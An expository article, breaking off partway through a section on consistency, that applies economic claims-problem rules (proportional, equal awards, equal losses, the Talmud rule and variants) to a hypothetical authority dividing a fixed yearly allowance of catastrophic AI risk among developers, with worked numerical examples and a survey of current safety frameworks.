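# Dividing a fixed allowance of catastrophic AI risk among competing requests: the proportional, equal-awards, equal-losses and Talmud rules

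## When requests for risk exceed the amount allowed

A catastrophic risk allowance is a ceiling on the probability that an activity causes a defined disaster within a year. For artificial intelligence (AI), an authority would first define a catastrophe, for example by the number of deaths or the amount of economic damage. It would then set the highest yearly probability of catastrophe it will tolerate from all AI development combined, and divide that probability among the developers or states that want to build and run advanced systems. Each would have to keep the risk from its own systems within its share. If their requests add up to more than the ceiling, some must receive less than they asked for, and the authority needs a method for deciding who receives less and how much less.

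Economists have studied this kind of division formally since the early 1980s, usually for money, as when a firm fails with debts greater than its assets and a court has to split what is left among the creditors. They call this a claims problem, or a bankruptcy problem, and have proposed many rules for solving it and proved theorems about how the rules behave. The theorems hold for any divisible thing that claimants want more of than there is. The AI case is hypothetical, because no authority divides AI risk in this way, and nobody appears to have published an application of the rules to it.

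Numerical limits on risk are common in other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". These limits apply per unit of activity, either an hour of flight or a year of one plant's operation. An airline can therefore double its flying without reducing the amount its rivals may fly, and total risk can grow with the industry. When the limit is instead on the total risk from all AI developers,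 a larger share for one leaves less for the others.

### What developers commit to now

The closest equivalents to such ceilings in AI are the frontier AI safety frameworks that several developers have voluntarily published since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these as plans for evaluating, monitoring and controlling the developers' most advanced systems. The frameworks share a general approach but define risk tiers and thresholds differently. Some include a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk the company is willing to accept.

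Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nearly all the companies scored below 10% on defining a risk tolerance, though Meta reached 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. Most of the frameworks describe in words the outcomes the company wants to prevent, but none combines a probability with a severity, as an allowance would require.

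Some companies put figures on the severity of harm but not on its yearly probability. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Its threshold is at least ten times higher for deaths and a hundred times higher for money. A shared allowance would need one definition for all developers, because a developer's risk would depend heavily on which definition it used.

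Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with strong unpublished practices may score too low, and one that ignores its own promises may score too high. They also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though less directly, because it grades each framework as a whole. Seven experts judged nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026, and grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks, which still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. It advised even Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones that track risk.

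A developer would probably struggle to work out how much risk to request. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers mostly use capability thresholds (levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards) as a proxy for risk. Developers' frameworks often lack explicit criteria for adding up the separate dangers of one system, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Some developers also judge their risk against that of competitors. Stelling and colleagues point to clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that let each company weigh its safeguards against what competitors do. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such a moving baseline can let absolute risk rise across the industry without anyone noticing. Under a shared total, by contrast, the more risk one developer already imposes, the less remains for others.

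Legislators have started to require frameworks. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act must submit theirs to the EU AI Office, and California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But no regulator, legislature or treaty body has set a total amount of risk for all developers to share.

### Proposals for shared limits

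In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026), Joel Christoph proposed that governments copy emissions trading. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power available for them in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits, measured in units of computing power. Independent evaluations would help set a risk multiplier, so a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and escalating penalties would help enforce the system.

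A careless developer with a multiplier of 2 would need four times as many permits as a careful one with a multiplier of 0.5 for the same compute. If multipliers exactly matched the danger per unit of compute, a fixed stock of permits would be a fixed allowance of risk. Christoph does not claim that they do, and he grants that "compute is not harm" and that developers might break up their workloads to stay below the threshold. His scheme also allocates permits by market price, so it needs no formula for reducing requests.

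On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limiting how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying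 that there are no limits.

That may be harsh. But even a strict version would cap capability rather than risk, so there would be no fixed amount to divide. Any number of labs could stay just below the same capability limit without leaving less room for others, and total risk could rise with each one.

### O'Neill's model

Thomson (2014) surveys the field in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* and traces the formal study of these problems to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill. O'Neill collected division puzzles from antiquity and the Middle Ages and gave them a common mathematical form.

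The model has few ingredients. There are n claimants, and claimant i makes a request cᵢ, which is zero or more. There is an allowance E, which economists call the endowment or the estate, just as they call a request a claim. A claims problem is a set of requests whose sum is at least as large as E. A solution is a list of awards, one number xᵢ for each claimant, that meets three conditions:

- xᵢ ≥ 0 for every claimant, so no award is negative;
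- xᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every claimant, so nobody receives more than it requested;
- x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = E, so the awards use up the whole allowance.

Thomson calls these conditions non-negativity, claims boundedness and balance. In the AI setting, non-negativity means that the authority cannot order a developer to remove more risk than it adds. Claims boundedness means that the authority cannot allow a developer more risk than it requested. Balance requires the authority to hand out the whole allowance. This is natural for money, since no creditor is better off if the court keeps some of it, but it is doubtful for risk, because leaving some of the allowance unused makes everyone safer.

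The same mathematics applies to dividing the cost of a public project among members of a group who can jointly afford it. In that case, each member wants a small share. Developers who apply for permission to impose risk are in the position of creditors, because each wants as much as it can use.

### Three developers and 200 units

Let one unit be a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year. The allowance is 200 units, and three developers, A, B and C, request 100, 200 and 300.

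| | Units | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Request of A | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Request of B | 200 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Request of C | 300 | 3 in 10,000 |
| All requests | 600 | 6 in 10,000 |
| Allowance | 200 | 2 in 10,000 |

These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A yearly chance of 2 in 10,000 comes to about 2% over a century.

Adding the requests up needs some justification, because probabilities do not add in general. Suppose three developers imposed independent risks of 10%, 20% and 30% a year. The chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 49.6%, well short of the 60% that addition gives. Addition overshoots because it counts a year with two catastrophes twice. When the probabilities are tiny, such years almost vanish. For the requests of A, B and C the exact calculation is

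1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0002) × (1 − 0.0003) ≈ 0.00059989,

or 599.89 units against a sum of 600. The authority can therefore add and subtract units of risk much as a court adds and subtracts dollars, provided that one developer's conduct does not change the danger from another's.

The requests exceed the allowance by 400 units, and the three conditions do little to determine how that shortfall is divided. Awards of 100, 100 and 0 to A, B and C satisfy them, and so do awards of 0, 0 and 200. Even if the authority awards only whole units, 15,251 different lists of awards satisfy the conditions.

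### Rules and axioms

A rule assigns exactly one list of awards to every claims problem. An authority that adopts a rule can no longer look at who is asking and then pick a list it likes.

The simplest rule is a queue. The authority fixes an order and gives each claimant in turn its full request, or whatever remains if that is less. In the order A, B, C, developer A receives 100 units, B receives the remaining 100 and C receives nothing. O'Neill proposed a more even-handed version, the random arrival rule, which averages the results of all possible queues. With three developers, there are six. A receives 100 units in the two queues where it is first and nothing in the other four, because B or C has already taken all 200, so its average is 33.3. B receives 200 units in the two queues where it is first, 100 in the queue A, B, C and nothing in the other three, so its average is 83.3. C's average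 is also 83.3.

Economists choose among rules by stating axioms, which are properties one may require a rule to have in every claims problem. Many of the field's theorems show that only one rule satisfies a particular short list of axioms. We begin with two modest axioms.

The equal treatment of equals axiom requires that two claimants with the same request receive the same award. The fixed queue violates it. If A and B both request 200 units, A receives the whole allowance and B receives nothing, only because B is behind A in the queue. Random arrival satisfies the axiom because each claimant occupies each place equally often across the six queues.

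Claims monotonicity requires that a claimant who raises its request never receive less, provided the other requests and the allowance stay the same. Thomson observes that monotonicity properties are easy to meet in this model, and both the fixed queue and random arrival satisfy this one. A procedure that serves the smallest request first and splits what remains equally between tied claimants violates it. Suppose the allowance is 200 units and A, B and C request 100, 200 and 300. A is served first and gets its 100 units. If A raises its request to 250, B is served first and takes the whole allowance, so A gets nothing. This procedure still treats equals equally. The fixed queue satisfies claims monotonicity without treating equals equally, so neither axiom implies the other.

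Claims monotonicity is easy to justify for creditors, because being owed more by a bankrupt firm should not reduce what a creditor collects.

### Who writes the request

O'Neill's model takes the requests as given. This is mostly reasonable in a bankruptcy, where a creditor's claim rests on a loan contract or an unpaid invoice that predates the firm's failure and that a court can inspect. A developer that asks for 300 units has no such document. It chooses the number itself, based on a forecast about systems it may not have built yet, and outsiders can check that forecast only imperfectly. The developer's true claim is the part of the request it could justify if everything were known. The authority sees the request but has to guess the true claim.

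Developers applying for shares of a fixed allowance also have reason to ask for more risk than they need, because a larger award leaves room for cheaper safeguards or a faster schedule. Under an ordinary safety regulator, they have reason to make their systems look less dangerous than they are. Claims monotonicity protects an honest creditor, but here it also guarantees that a developer who inflates its request won't receive a smaller award as a result.

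Under random arrival, a developer that overstates its claim can reduce the others' awards. Suppose A's true claim is 100 units but it requests 200. All three requests are then at least as large as the allowance, so whoever is first in the queue takes everything, and each developer averages 66.7 units. A's award doubles from 33.3 units to 66.7. Because the awards must still sum to 200, B's and C's fall from 83.3 units to 66.7 each.

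## How the four rules divide the same allowance

Of the many rules besides random arrival, four get most of the attention in the literature: the proportional rule, constrained equal awards, constrained equal losses and the Talmud rule. All four treat equals equally and satisfy claims monotonicity, so we cannot choose between them on those axioms. The choice would matter a great deal to the developers. With 200 units to share and requests of 100, 200 and 300 from A, B and C, A gets between 0 and 66.7 units depending on the rule, and C gets between 66.7 and 150.

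### The proportional rule

The proportional rule gives every claimant the same fraction of its request. If S is the sum of all requests, claimant i receives

xᵢ = (E / S) × cᵢ.

Under the proportional rule, the authority adds up the requests, divides the allowance by the total and multiplies each request by the result. Here 200 / 600 is one third, so A receives 33.3 units, B 66.7 and C 100.

Aumann writes in *Game Theory in the Talmud* (2002) that modern law often uses proportional division, because every dollar of debt should count the same, so that "one looks at dollars rather than people". *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where justice means treating equals equally and unequals in proportion to their relevant differences.

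For risk, the relevant difference is presumably need. If C's planned systems really carry three times the risk of A's, C needs a larger award than A to run them, and cutting each request by two thirds affects both plans equally. The argument is strongest when developers can scale their plans down by any amount. A developer whose only planned system carries a risk of 100 units may have no use for an award of 33.3.

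The proportional rule keeps the ratios between requests intact, but it can leave a small claimant with very little. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues warn that this can happen when requests differ widely. If C requested 2,700 units instead of 300, A's award would drop from 33.3 units to 6.7, even though A's request had not changed.

### Constrained equal awards

Constrained equal awards (CEA) gives all claimants the same amount, except that none receives more than it requested. In symbols,

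xᵢ = min(cᵢ, λ),

where λ is a common level that the authority sets so that the awards add up to E.

Thomson describes a filling procedure that finds this level. The authority hands out the allowance unit by unit, dividing each unit equally among the claimants. Once everyone holds as much as the smallest request, the claimant that made it receives no more. The others go on sharing equally until they reach the second-smallest request, and so on until the allowance runs out.

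The allowance of 200 units runs out before any developer receives its full request, because raising all three to A's request of 100 would take 300 units. So λ is 200 / 3, and each developer receives 66.7 units.

A larger allowance shows the cap at work. Suppose the authority has 400 units. An equal split would give everyone 133.3, which is more than A requested. A therefore stops at 100, and the level for the other two must solve

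100 + 2λ = 400.

This gives λ = 150, which is less than B's request, so nobody else reaches its cap. The awards are 100, 150 and 150.

The usual defence of CEA is that the claimants have equal standing. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues connect it with the principle of equality before the law in the *Mishneh Torah*, the twelfth-century code of Jewish law by Maimonides, who adopted the rule for dividing estates. Aumann offers a more practical argument for small estates. If the estate is no larger than the smallest debt, every creditor has a claim to all of it, and the part of a debt that exceeds the estate is arguably irrelevant because nobody can collect it.

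Aumann's argument applies to B and C, who each requested at least the whole allowance, but not to A, who requested only half of it and still receives as much as they do. CEA favours smaller claimants, giving A two thirds of its request, B one third and C 22%. A large developer could fairly object that the rule gives its needs too little weight.

### Constrained equal losses

Constrained equal losses (CEL) makes all claimants fall short of their requests by the same amount, except that none receives less than zero:

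xᵢ = max(cᵢ − λ, 0).

Here λ is the common shortfall, and the authority again sets it so that the awards add up to E.

The equal-losses rule runs the filling procedure backwards. The authority starts from 600 units, enough to meet every request, and cuts all three developers' awards equally. When the allowance has fallen to 300, each developer has lost 100 units and the awards are 0, 100 and 200. A has no units left, so the next 100 units of cuts take 50 each from B and C. This brings the allowance down to 200 and the awards to 0, 50 and 150.

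The authority can also solve for λ directly. The total shortfall is 400 units, or 133.3 each, but A would then receive −33.3 units. Setting A's award to zero leaves

(200 − λ) + (300 − λ) = 200,

so λ = 150.

The argument for CEL is equal sacrifice. Schecter (2012), in *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*, finds a version of it in Maimonides's treatment of auctions. If every bidder backs out, the seller loses the highest bid, and the bidders must make up that loss in equal parts. After bids of 100, 200 and 300, each would pay 100. Schecter notes that Maimonides gave only a numerical example, so the general rule is a guess.

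Equal losses in units may be very unequal in effect. B and C each lose 150 units, which is three quarters of B's request but only half of C's. A loses only 100 units, but that is its whole request, and an award of zero would bar it from running any system that carries a measurable risk of catastrophe. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) observes that CEL favours large claimants. Under a tight allowance, the rule can leave smaller claimants with nothing.

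### Dividing what is there and dividing what is missing

CEA and CEL are two versions of the same procedure. An authority can think of its task as handing out the 200 units it has, or as sharing out the 400 units it lacks. Economists call two rules dual if one divides the amount available exactly as the other divides the amount missing. For a rule R and its dual R*,

R(c, E) = c − R*(c, S − E).

We can check this for CEL by treating the missing 400 units as an allowance and dividing them under CEA. As calculated above, this gives shortfalls of 100, 150 and 150. Subtracting these from the requests leaves the CEL awards of 0, 50 and 150.

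Some rules are their own duals. If the authority divides the missing 400 units proportionally, A, B and C lose 66.7, 133.3 and 200 units. They keep 33.3, 66.7 and 100, the same amounts they get when the authority divides the allowance itself proportionally. Thomson lists the proportional, Talmud and random arrival rules as self-dual.

Duality matters when the same decision can be framed in two ways. One official might propose dividing permits for 200 units of risk equally, and another might propose cutting everyone's plans by the same amount. Both proposals sound even-handed, but A receives 66.7 units under the first and nothing under the second. A self-dual rule gives the same division whichever way the authority frames the decision.

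Self-duality also determines the awards when the allowance is exactly half the total requested. The total available then equals the total shortfall, so each claimant's award must equal its own shortfall, which means each claimant receives half of its request.

### Two people and one garment

The Talmud rule began as a rule for two claimants. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish oral law from about the year 200 that forms the core of the Talmud, describes two people holding the same garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The first receives three quarters and the second receives one quarter.

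Proportional division would have given them two thirds and one third, and equal division half each. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, explained the ruling by noting that the person who claims half concedes the other half, so they only disagree about one half of the garment, and they split that equally. Aumann cites a parallel case in the Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah. There one person claims everything and the other a third, and they receive five sixths and one sixth.

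Thomson's name for this rule is concede-and-divide. Each claimant concedes to the other whatever part of the allowance it did not request, and the two halve the rest:

xᵢ = max(E − cⱼ, 0) + ½ [E − max(E − cᵢ, 0) − max(E − cⱼ, 0)].

Suppose A and B are the only developers and there are 125 units to share. A requested 100, so it concedes the other 25 to B. B requested 200, which is more than the total, so it concedes nothing. They split the remaining 100 units equally, which gives A 50 units and B 75.

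Schecter follows the awards as the amount grows. Up to 100 units, A and B both request the whole amount and split it equally. Between 100 and 200 units, A concedes each additional unit to B, so A's award stays at 50. Above 200 units, both developers concede something, and they again split each additional unit equally. At 200 units, each is 50 units short of its request, and their shortfalls remain equal as they shrink to zero at 300. Concede-and-divide therefore gives equal awards when the allowance is small and equal losses when it is large.

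Calo-Blanco (2026), in *The exclusion dilation operator for bilateral claims problems*, notes that several quite different rules, including random arrival, give the same division as concede-and-divide when there are two claimants. Under random arrival with 125 units, A receives 100 if it is first in the queue and nothing if it is second, so its average award is 50.

The rules give different divisions once there are three claimants. If A requests 100 of 200 units, it concedes the other 100 to B and C together, and the principle does not determine how B and C should share them.

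### The three widows

In another passage of the Mishnah, a man has died and left three widows, whose marriage contracts entitle them to 100, 200 and 300 zuz (a silver coin). These debts match the requests of A, B and C. His estate is too small to pay them all, and the Mishnah gives the division for three sizes of estate.

| Estate | Debt of 100 | Debt of 200 | Debt of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
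| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The awards from the smallest estate seem to follow equal division and those from the largest proportional division, but the awards from the estate of 200 fit neither. Commentators puzzled over them for well over a thousand years. Rabbi Isaac Alfasi wrote in the eleventh century that his predecessors could not make sense of the passage, and one modern scholar suspected copying errors.

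Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, two mathematicians at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, solved the puzzle in a 1985 paper. They noticed that any two of the widows split their combined award by concede-and-divide. When the estate is 200, the widows owed 100 and 200 receive 125 between them, which concede-and-divide splits into 50 and 75. The same is true of the widows owed 100 and 300. The widows owed 200 and 300 receive 150 between them, and since each claims all of it, they get 75 each. Aumann and Maschler proved that every claims problem has exactly one list of awards with this property.

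Other lists fail the test. Proportional division gives A 33.3 units and B 66.7, for a total of 100. Both requested at least 100, so concede-and-divide would give them 50 each. Aumann also considers a division of 33.3, 83.3 and 83.3, which appears in Talmudic sources and equals the random arrival awards. A and B then hold 116.7 units, which concede-and-divide would split into 50 and 66.7.

The general formula is simpler than its history. The Talmud rule gives equal awards, capped at half of each request, as long as the allowance is at most half of all requests. Above that, everyone receives at least half of its request, and the rule equalises the shortfalls:

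- if E ≤ S/2, then xᵢ = min(cᵢ/2, λ);
- if E ≥ S/2, then xᵢ = max(cᵢ/2, cᵢ − λ).

For A, B and C, half the total requested is 300 units, which is more than the allowance of 200, so the formula for small allowances applies. The caps are 50, 100 and 150. An equal split of 66.7 would put A over its cap, so A gets 50. B and C split the remaining 150 equally and get 75 each, which is below both of their caps.

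### How the widows' shares might have come about

The Jerusalem Talmud contains a hint of how the division might have worked in practice. *Talmudic Bankruptcy Problem* (Elishakoff and Bégin-Drolet, 2009) cites the sage Samuel, who said that the third creditor authorises the second to deal with the first and tell her, "your claim is 100, right? Take 50 and go."

On this reading, B and C act as a single claimant when they negotiate with A. Together they ask for all 200 units, while A asks for 100 and concedes the other 100. Halving the contested 100 gives A its 50 units and leaves 150 for B and C. Each of them claims all of the 150, so they split it equally.

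The procedure fails when the estate is 100, because A would get 50 and the two claimants with larger claims would get only 25 each. In the version that Thomson attributes to Aumann and Maschler, the claimants switch to equal division whenever a step would put the awards or the losses in a different order from the claims. Each claimant then gets 33.3, as in the Mishnah.

Aumann and Maschler had reached the answer less directly, through game theory. Schecter explains that the excess of any group of claimants is its combined award minus what it could secure if everybody outside the group first received their full claims. The nucleolus, a standard solution in cooperative game theory, is the list of awards that makes the smallest excess, which belongs to the worst-treated group, as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

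With 200 units, B and C together can secure 100, because A would take at most 100. Every other group, including each developer alone, can secure nothing. If A's award is x, then A's excess is x and the joint excess of B and C is (200 − x) − 100, or 100 − x. The smaller of these two numbers is largest when x = 50. B and C then hold 150 units, and splitting them equally makes their smaller individual excess as large as possible. The awards are again 50, 75 and 75.

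The rule's fit with all three cases is hard to dismiss as luck, but it does not prove that the Mishnah was written with the rule in mind. Maimonides divided estates by CEA, which would give the widows equal shares in all three cases. Schecter also points out that the analogy is imperfect, because the two claims to the garment cannot both be valid, whereas the widows' debts are all genuine. Developers' requests are more like the debts, since all of them could be fully justified and still add up to more than the allowance, so a developer that requests 100 of 200 units has not agreed that the others deserve the remaining 100.

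Another defense of the switch at one half uses the Talmudic principle that "more than half is like the whole". Schecter describes how the principle applies to loans. If a borrower's property is worth less than half of the loan, the lender has presumably not counted on it for repayment, so anything collected from it is a gain. If it is worth more than half, the lender expects repayment and experiences any shortfall as a loss. By the same reasoning, developers would compare what they gain when the allowance is a third of their total requests, and what they lose when it is two thirds.

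### The awards compared

| Rule | A (requests 100) | B (requests 200) | C (requests 300) | What the rule equalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | Fraction of the request |
| CEA | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | Awards |
| CEL | 0 | 50 | 150 | Shortfalls |
| Talmud | 50 | 75 | 75 | Awards, up to half of each request |

A would rank the rules CEA, Talmud, proportional, CEL, and C would rank them in the reverse order. B does best under the Talmud rule. If the three developers voted on the rule after seeing this table, the Talmud rule would beat each of the others by two votes to one. This result depends on the size of the allowance. With 400 units to share, A and B would both do better under CEA than under the Talmud rule.

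### From nothing to everything

The differences between the rules are easier to see when the allowance varies and the requests stay at 100, 200 and 300. The next table lists the awards to A, B and C in that order.

| Allowance | Proportional | CEA | CEL | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 100 | 16.7, 33.3, 50 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0, 0, 100 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
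| 200 | 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 0, 50, 150 | 50, 75, 75 |
| 300 | 50, 100, 150 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 200 | 50, 100, 150 |
| 400 | 66.7, 133.3, 200 | 100, 150, 150 | 33.3, 133.3, 233.3 | 50, 125, 225 |
| 500 | 83.3, 166.7, 250 | 100, 200, 200 | 66.7, 166.7, 266.7 | 66.7, 166.7, 266.7 |
| 600 | 100, 200, 300 | 100, 200, 300 | 100, 200, 300 | 100, 200, 300 |

The proportional rule gives one sixth of each new unit to A, one third to B and one half to C. CEA meets A's request in full once the allowance reaches 300 and B's once it reaches 500, so the last 100 units all go to C. Under CEL, C alone receives the first 100 units, B and C share the next 200, and A receives nothing until the allowance passes 300.

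Under the Talmud rule, the way additional units are divided changes when the allowance reaches 150, 250, 350 and 450 units. Elishakoff and Bégin-Drolet derive general formulas for these turning points with three creditors. All three developers share the first 150 units equally, which gives A half of its request. A then receives nothing more until the allowance reaches 450 units. B and C share the units from 150 to 250 equally, C alone receives those from 250 to 350, and B and C again share equally from 350 to 450. All three share the last 150 units equally. The Talmud awards are identical to the CEA awards up to 150 units and to the CEL awards from 450 units on.

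Marek Kaminski, a political scientist, designed a set of imaginary vessels that reproduces this pattern, and both Aumann and Schecter use it to explain the rule. Each claimant has a vessel of the same height, with a volume equal to its claim. Each vessel has a lower and an upper half of equal volume, joined by a very thin neck, and a thin tube connects all the vessels at the bottom. Liquid poured in settles at the same level in every vessel. A's lower half fills first, and the larger vessels keep filling while the liquid rises through A's long neck. Undivided vessels fill according to CEA if they stand side by side on the floor, and according to CEL if they hang with their rims level.

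A small developer like A can plan more easily because it receives 50 units whether the authority sets the allowance at 150 or at 450, but it gains nothing when the allowance triples. Elishakoff and Bégin-Drolet imagine the first widow learning that her share is still 50 zuz although the estate is worth 300 and not 200. They doubt that anyone could easily persuade her that this was just.

Under all four rules, multiplying the allowance and every request by ten also multiplies every award by ten. *Historical claims problems* (2025) calls this property scale invariance. Thomson warns that it is not just a harmless point about units of measurement. It means that low-stakes and high-stakes problems get the same treatment. An authority might accept that for money but not for catastrophic risk. It might want, for instance, to guarantee every developer a minimum when the total risk is tiny but concentrate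 the risk among fewer developers when the total is larger, which none of the four rules allows.

### Rules in between

The choice need not be limited to four rules. Juan Moreno-Ternero and Antonio Villar generalised the Talmud rule in 2006 by replacing one half with any fraction θ between 0 and 1. The result is the TAL-θ family:

- if E ≤ θS, then xᵢ = min(θcᵢ, λ);
- if E ≥ θS, then xᵢ = max(θcᵢ, cᵢ − λ).

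The fraction θ sets the point at which the rule switches from equalising awards to equalising losses. If θ = 1, the rule never switches and is CEA. If θ = 0, it equalises losses from the start and is CEL. The Talmud rule has θ = ½. These values use the notation of Zumer and colleagues. Thomson's survey has an extra factor of one half in the formula for small allowances, so the value of θ for a given rule can differ between sources.

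For the allowance of 200 units, the awards to A, B and C change with θ as follows.

| θ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CEL) | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 1/4 | 25 | 50 | 125 |
| 1/3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 1/2 (Talmud) | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 2/3 and above (including CEA) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The awards for θ = 1/3 equal the proportional awards because the allowance is exactly one third of all requests. This puts the rule at its switching point, where each requester receives a third of its request. With a different allowance, the two rules would give different awards.

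Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose another compromise, between proportional division and CEA. Every claimant first receives a fixed baseline, or its full request if that is smaller. The authority then divides what remains in proportion to the unmet parts of the requests. With a baseline of 40 units, the three developers first receive 120 units in total. Their unmet requests are 60, 160 and 260, and the remaining 80 units cover one sixth of each. The final awards are 50, 66.7 and 83.3. A receives the same as under the Talmud rule, while C receives more than under that rule but less than under proportional division. A baseline of zero gives the proportional rule, and the largest baseline the allowance can cover gives CEA.

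This two-step scheme is probably easier to explain to the public than the Talmud rule. The English Premier League shares its broadcasting revenue similarly, paying each club an equal amount and making further payments for performance. But the authority would have to defend its choice of baseline, just as it would a choice of θ.

### Which rule divides most equally

Economists compare the equality of two divisions using Lorenz dominance, which they also use to compare income distributions. They arrange the awards in each division from smallest to largest and add them up one by one. A division Lorenz dominates another with the same total if none of its running sums is smaller than the other's and at least one is larger. For example, its two smallest awards must add up to at least as much as the other division's two smallest.

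For the allowance of 200 units, the comparison gives a complete ranking.

| Rule | Smallest award | Sum of the two smallest |
|---|---|---|
| CEA | 66.7 | 133.3 |
| Talmud | 50 | 125 |
| Random arrival | 33.3 | 116.7 |
| Proportional | 33.3 | 100 |
| CEL | 0 | 50 |

Bosmans and Lauwers (2007), in *Lorenz comparisons of nine rules for the adjudication of conflicting claims*, worked out how much of such a ranking holds in general. CEA always ranks first, and CEL always ranks last among rules under which a larger request never brings a smaller award or a smaller shortfall. That condition is needed because a fixed queue with C at the front would give C all 200 units, which is even less equal than CEL.

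When the allowance is less than half the total requested, the Talmud rule divides it at least as equally as the proportional rule does. When the allowance is more than half, the reverse is true. With 400 units, for example, A receives 66.7 under the proportional rule and 50 under the Talmud rule. The Talmud rule is known for protecting small claimants, but it does so only when the allowance is below half the total.

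Neither random arrival nor the proportional rule always gives more equal awards than the other, even for small allowances. If two claimants request 20 and 30 units and there are 10 to share, random arrival gives them 5 each, which is more equal than the proportional awards of 4 and 6. But if three claimants request 10, 30 and 30 units and there are 30 to share, the smallest claimant receives 4.3 under the proportional rule and only 3.3 under random arrival. Within the TAL-θ family, however, Thomson reports Moreno-Ternero and Villar's result that a rule with a higher θ always Lorenz dominates one with a lower θ.

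A more direct test of protection is whether a rule guarantees a minimum. Bosmans and Lauwers consider a guarantee that each of n claimants receives at least 1/n of its request or 1/n of the allowance, whichever is smaller. CEA, the Talmud rule and random arrival always meet this guarantee, while the proportional rule and CEL do not. With an allowance of 100 units, the guaranteed minimum for each of the three developers is 33.3. The proportional rule gives A only 16.7, and CEL gives A and B nothing.

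Among the four rules, a more equal division of awards always means a less equal division of shortfalls, so the comparisons of awards above are reversed for shortfalls. Each developer's award and shortfall add up to its request, so a rule that gives the smallest claimants more leaves them with smaller shortfalls and the largest claimants with larger ones. With an allowance of 200 units, CEL leaves A, B and C short by 100, 150 and 150 units, while CEA leaves them short by 33.3, 133.3 and 233.3.

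## When a developer leaves or the allowance changes

The examples so far divide a fixed allowance once among three developers. A real authority would have to maintain its division for years. Developers would receive licences at different times, some would close down and others would enter, and the authority would raise or lower the total in response to new evidence about the dangers of AI. Economists have axioms for each of these changes, but not all four rules satisfy every axiom.

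### Leaving with an award

Suppose one developer receives its award and leaves the process while the others are still waiting. The authority then applies the same rule to the remaining developers, using their original requests and whatever is left of the allowance. A rule is consistent if they always get the same awards as before, whoever leaves. In symbols, let M be the group that stays, c_M the list of its members' requests and E_M the sum of their original awards. Then for every member i,

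Rᵢ(c_M, E_M) = Rᵢ(c, E).

Here, a developer that leaves with 50 units has a final licence and keeps operating, so it still imposes a risk of 50 units.

The Talmud rule gives A, B and C 50, 75 and 75 units. If A leaves with its 50, B and C share the remaining 150. This is less than half of their combined requests of 500, so the rule divides it equally and each gets 75 again. If C leaves with its 75 instead, A and B share 125. The rule caps A at half of its request, which is 50, and B gets the other 75.

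Random arrival, which averages the awards over all possible queues, fails the test. It gives A 33.3 units and B and C 83.3 each. If C leaves with its award, A and B have 116.7 units to share. A gets 100 units if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average rises to 50 and B's falls to 66.7. A gains because C's departure raises its chance of being first from one in three to one in two. Dietzenbacher, Tamura and Thomson (2023), in *Partial-implementation invariance and claims problems*, work through the same example with B leaving, and A again gets 50. If A leaves instead, B and C still get 83.3 units each, but a consistent rule has to pass the test whoever leaves.

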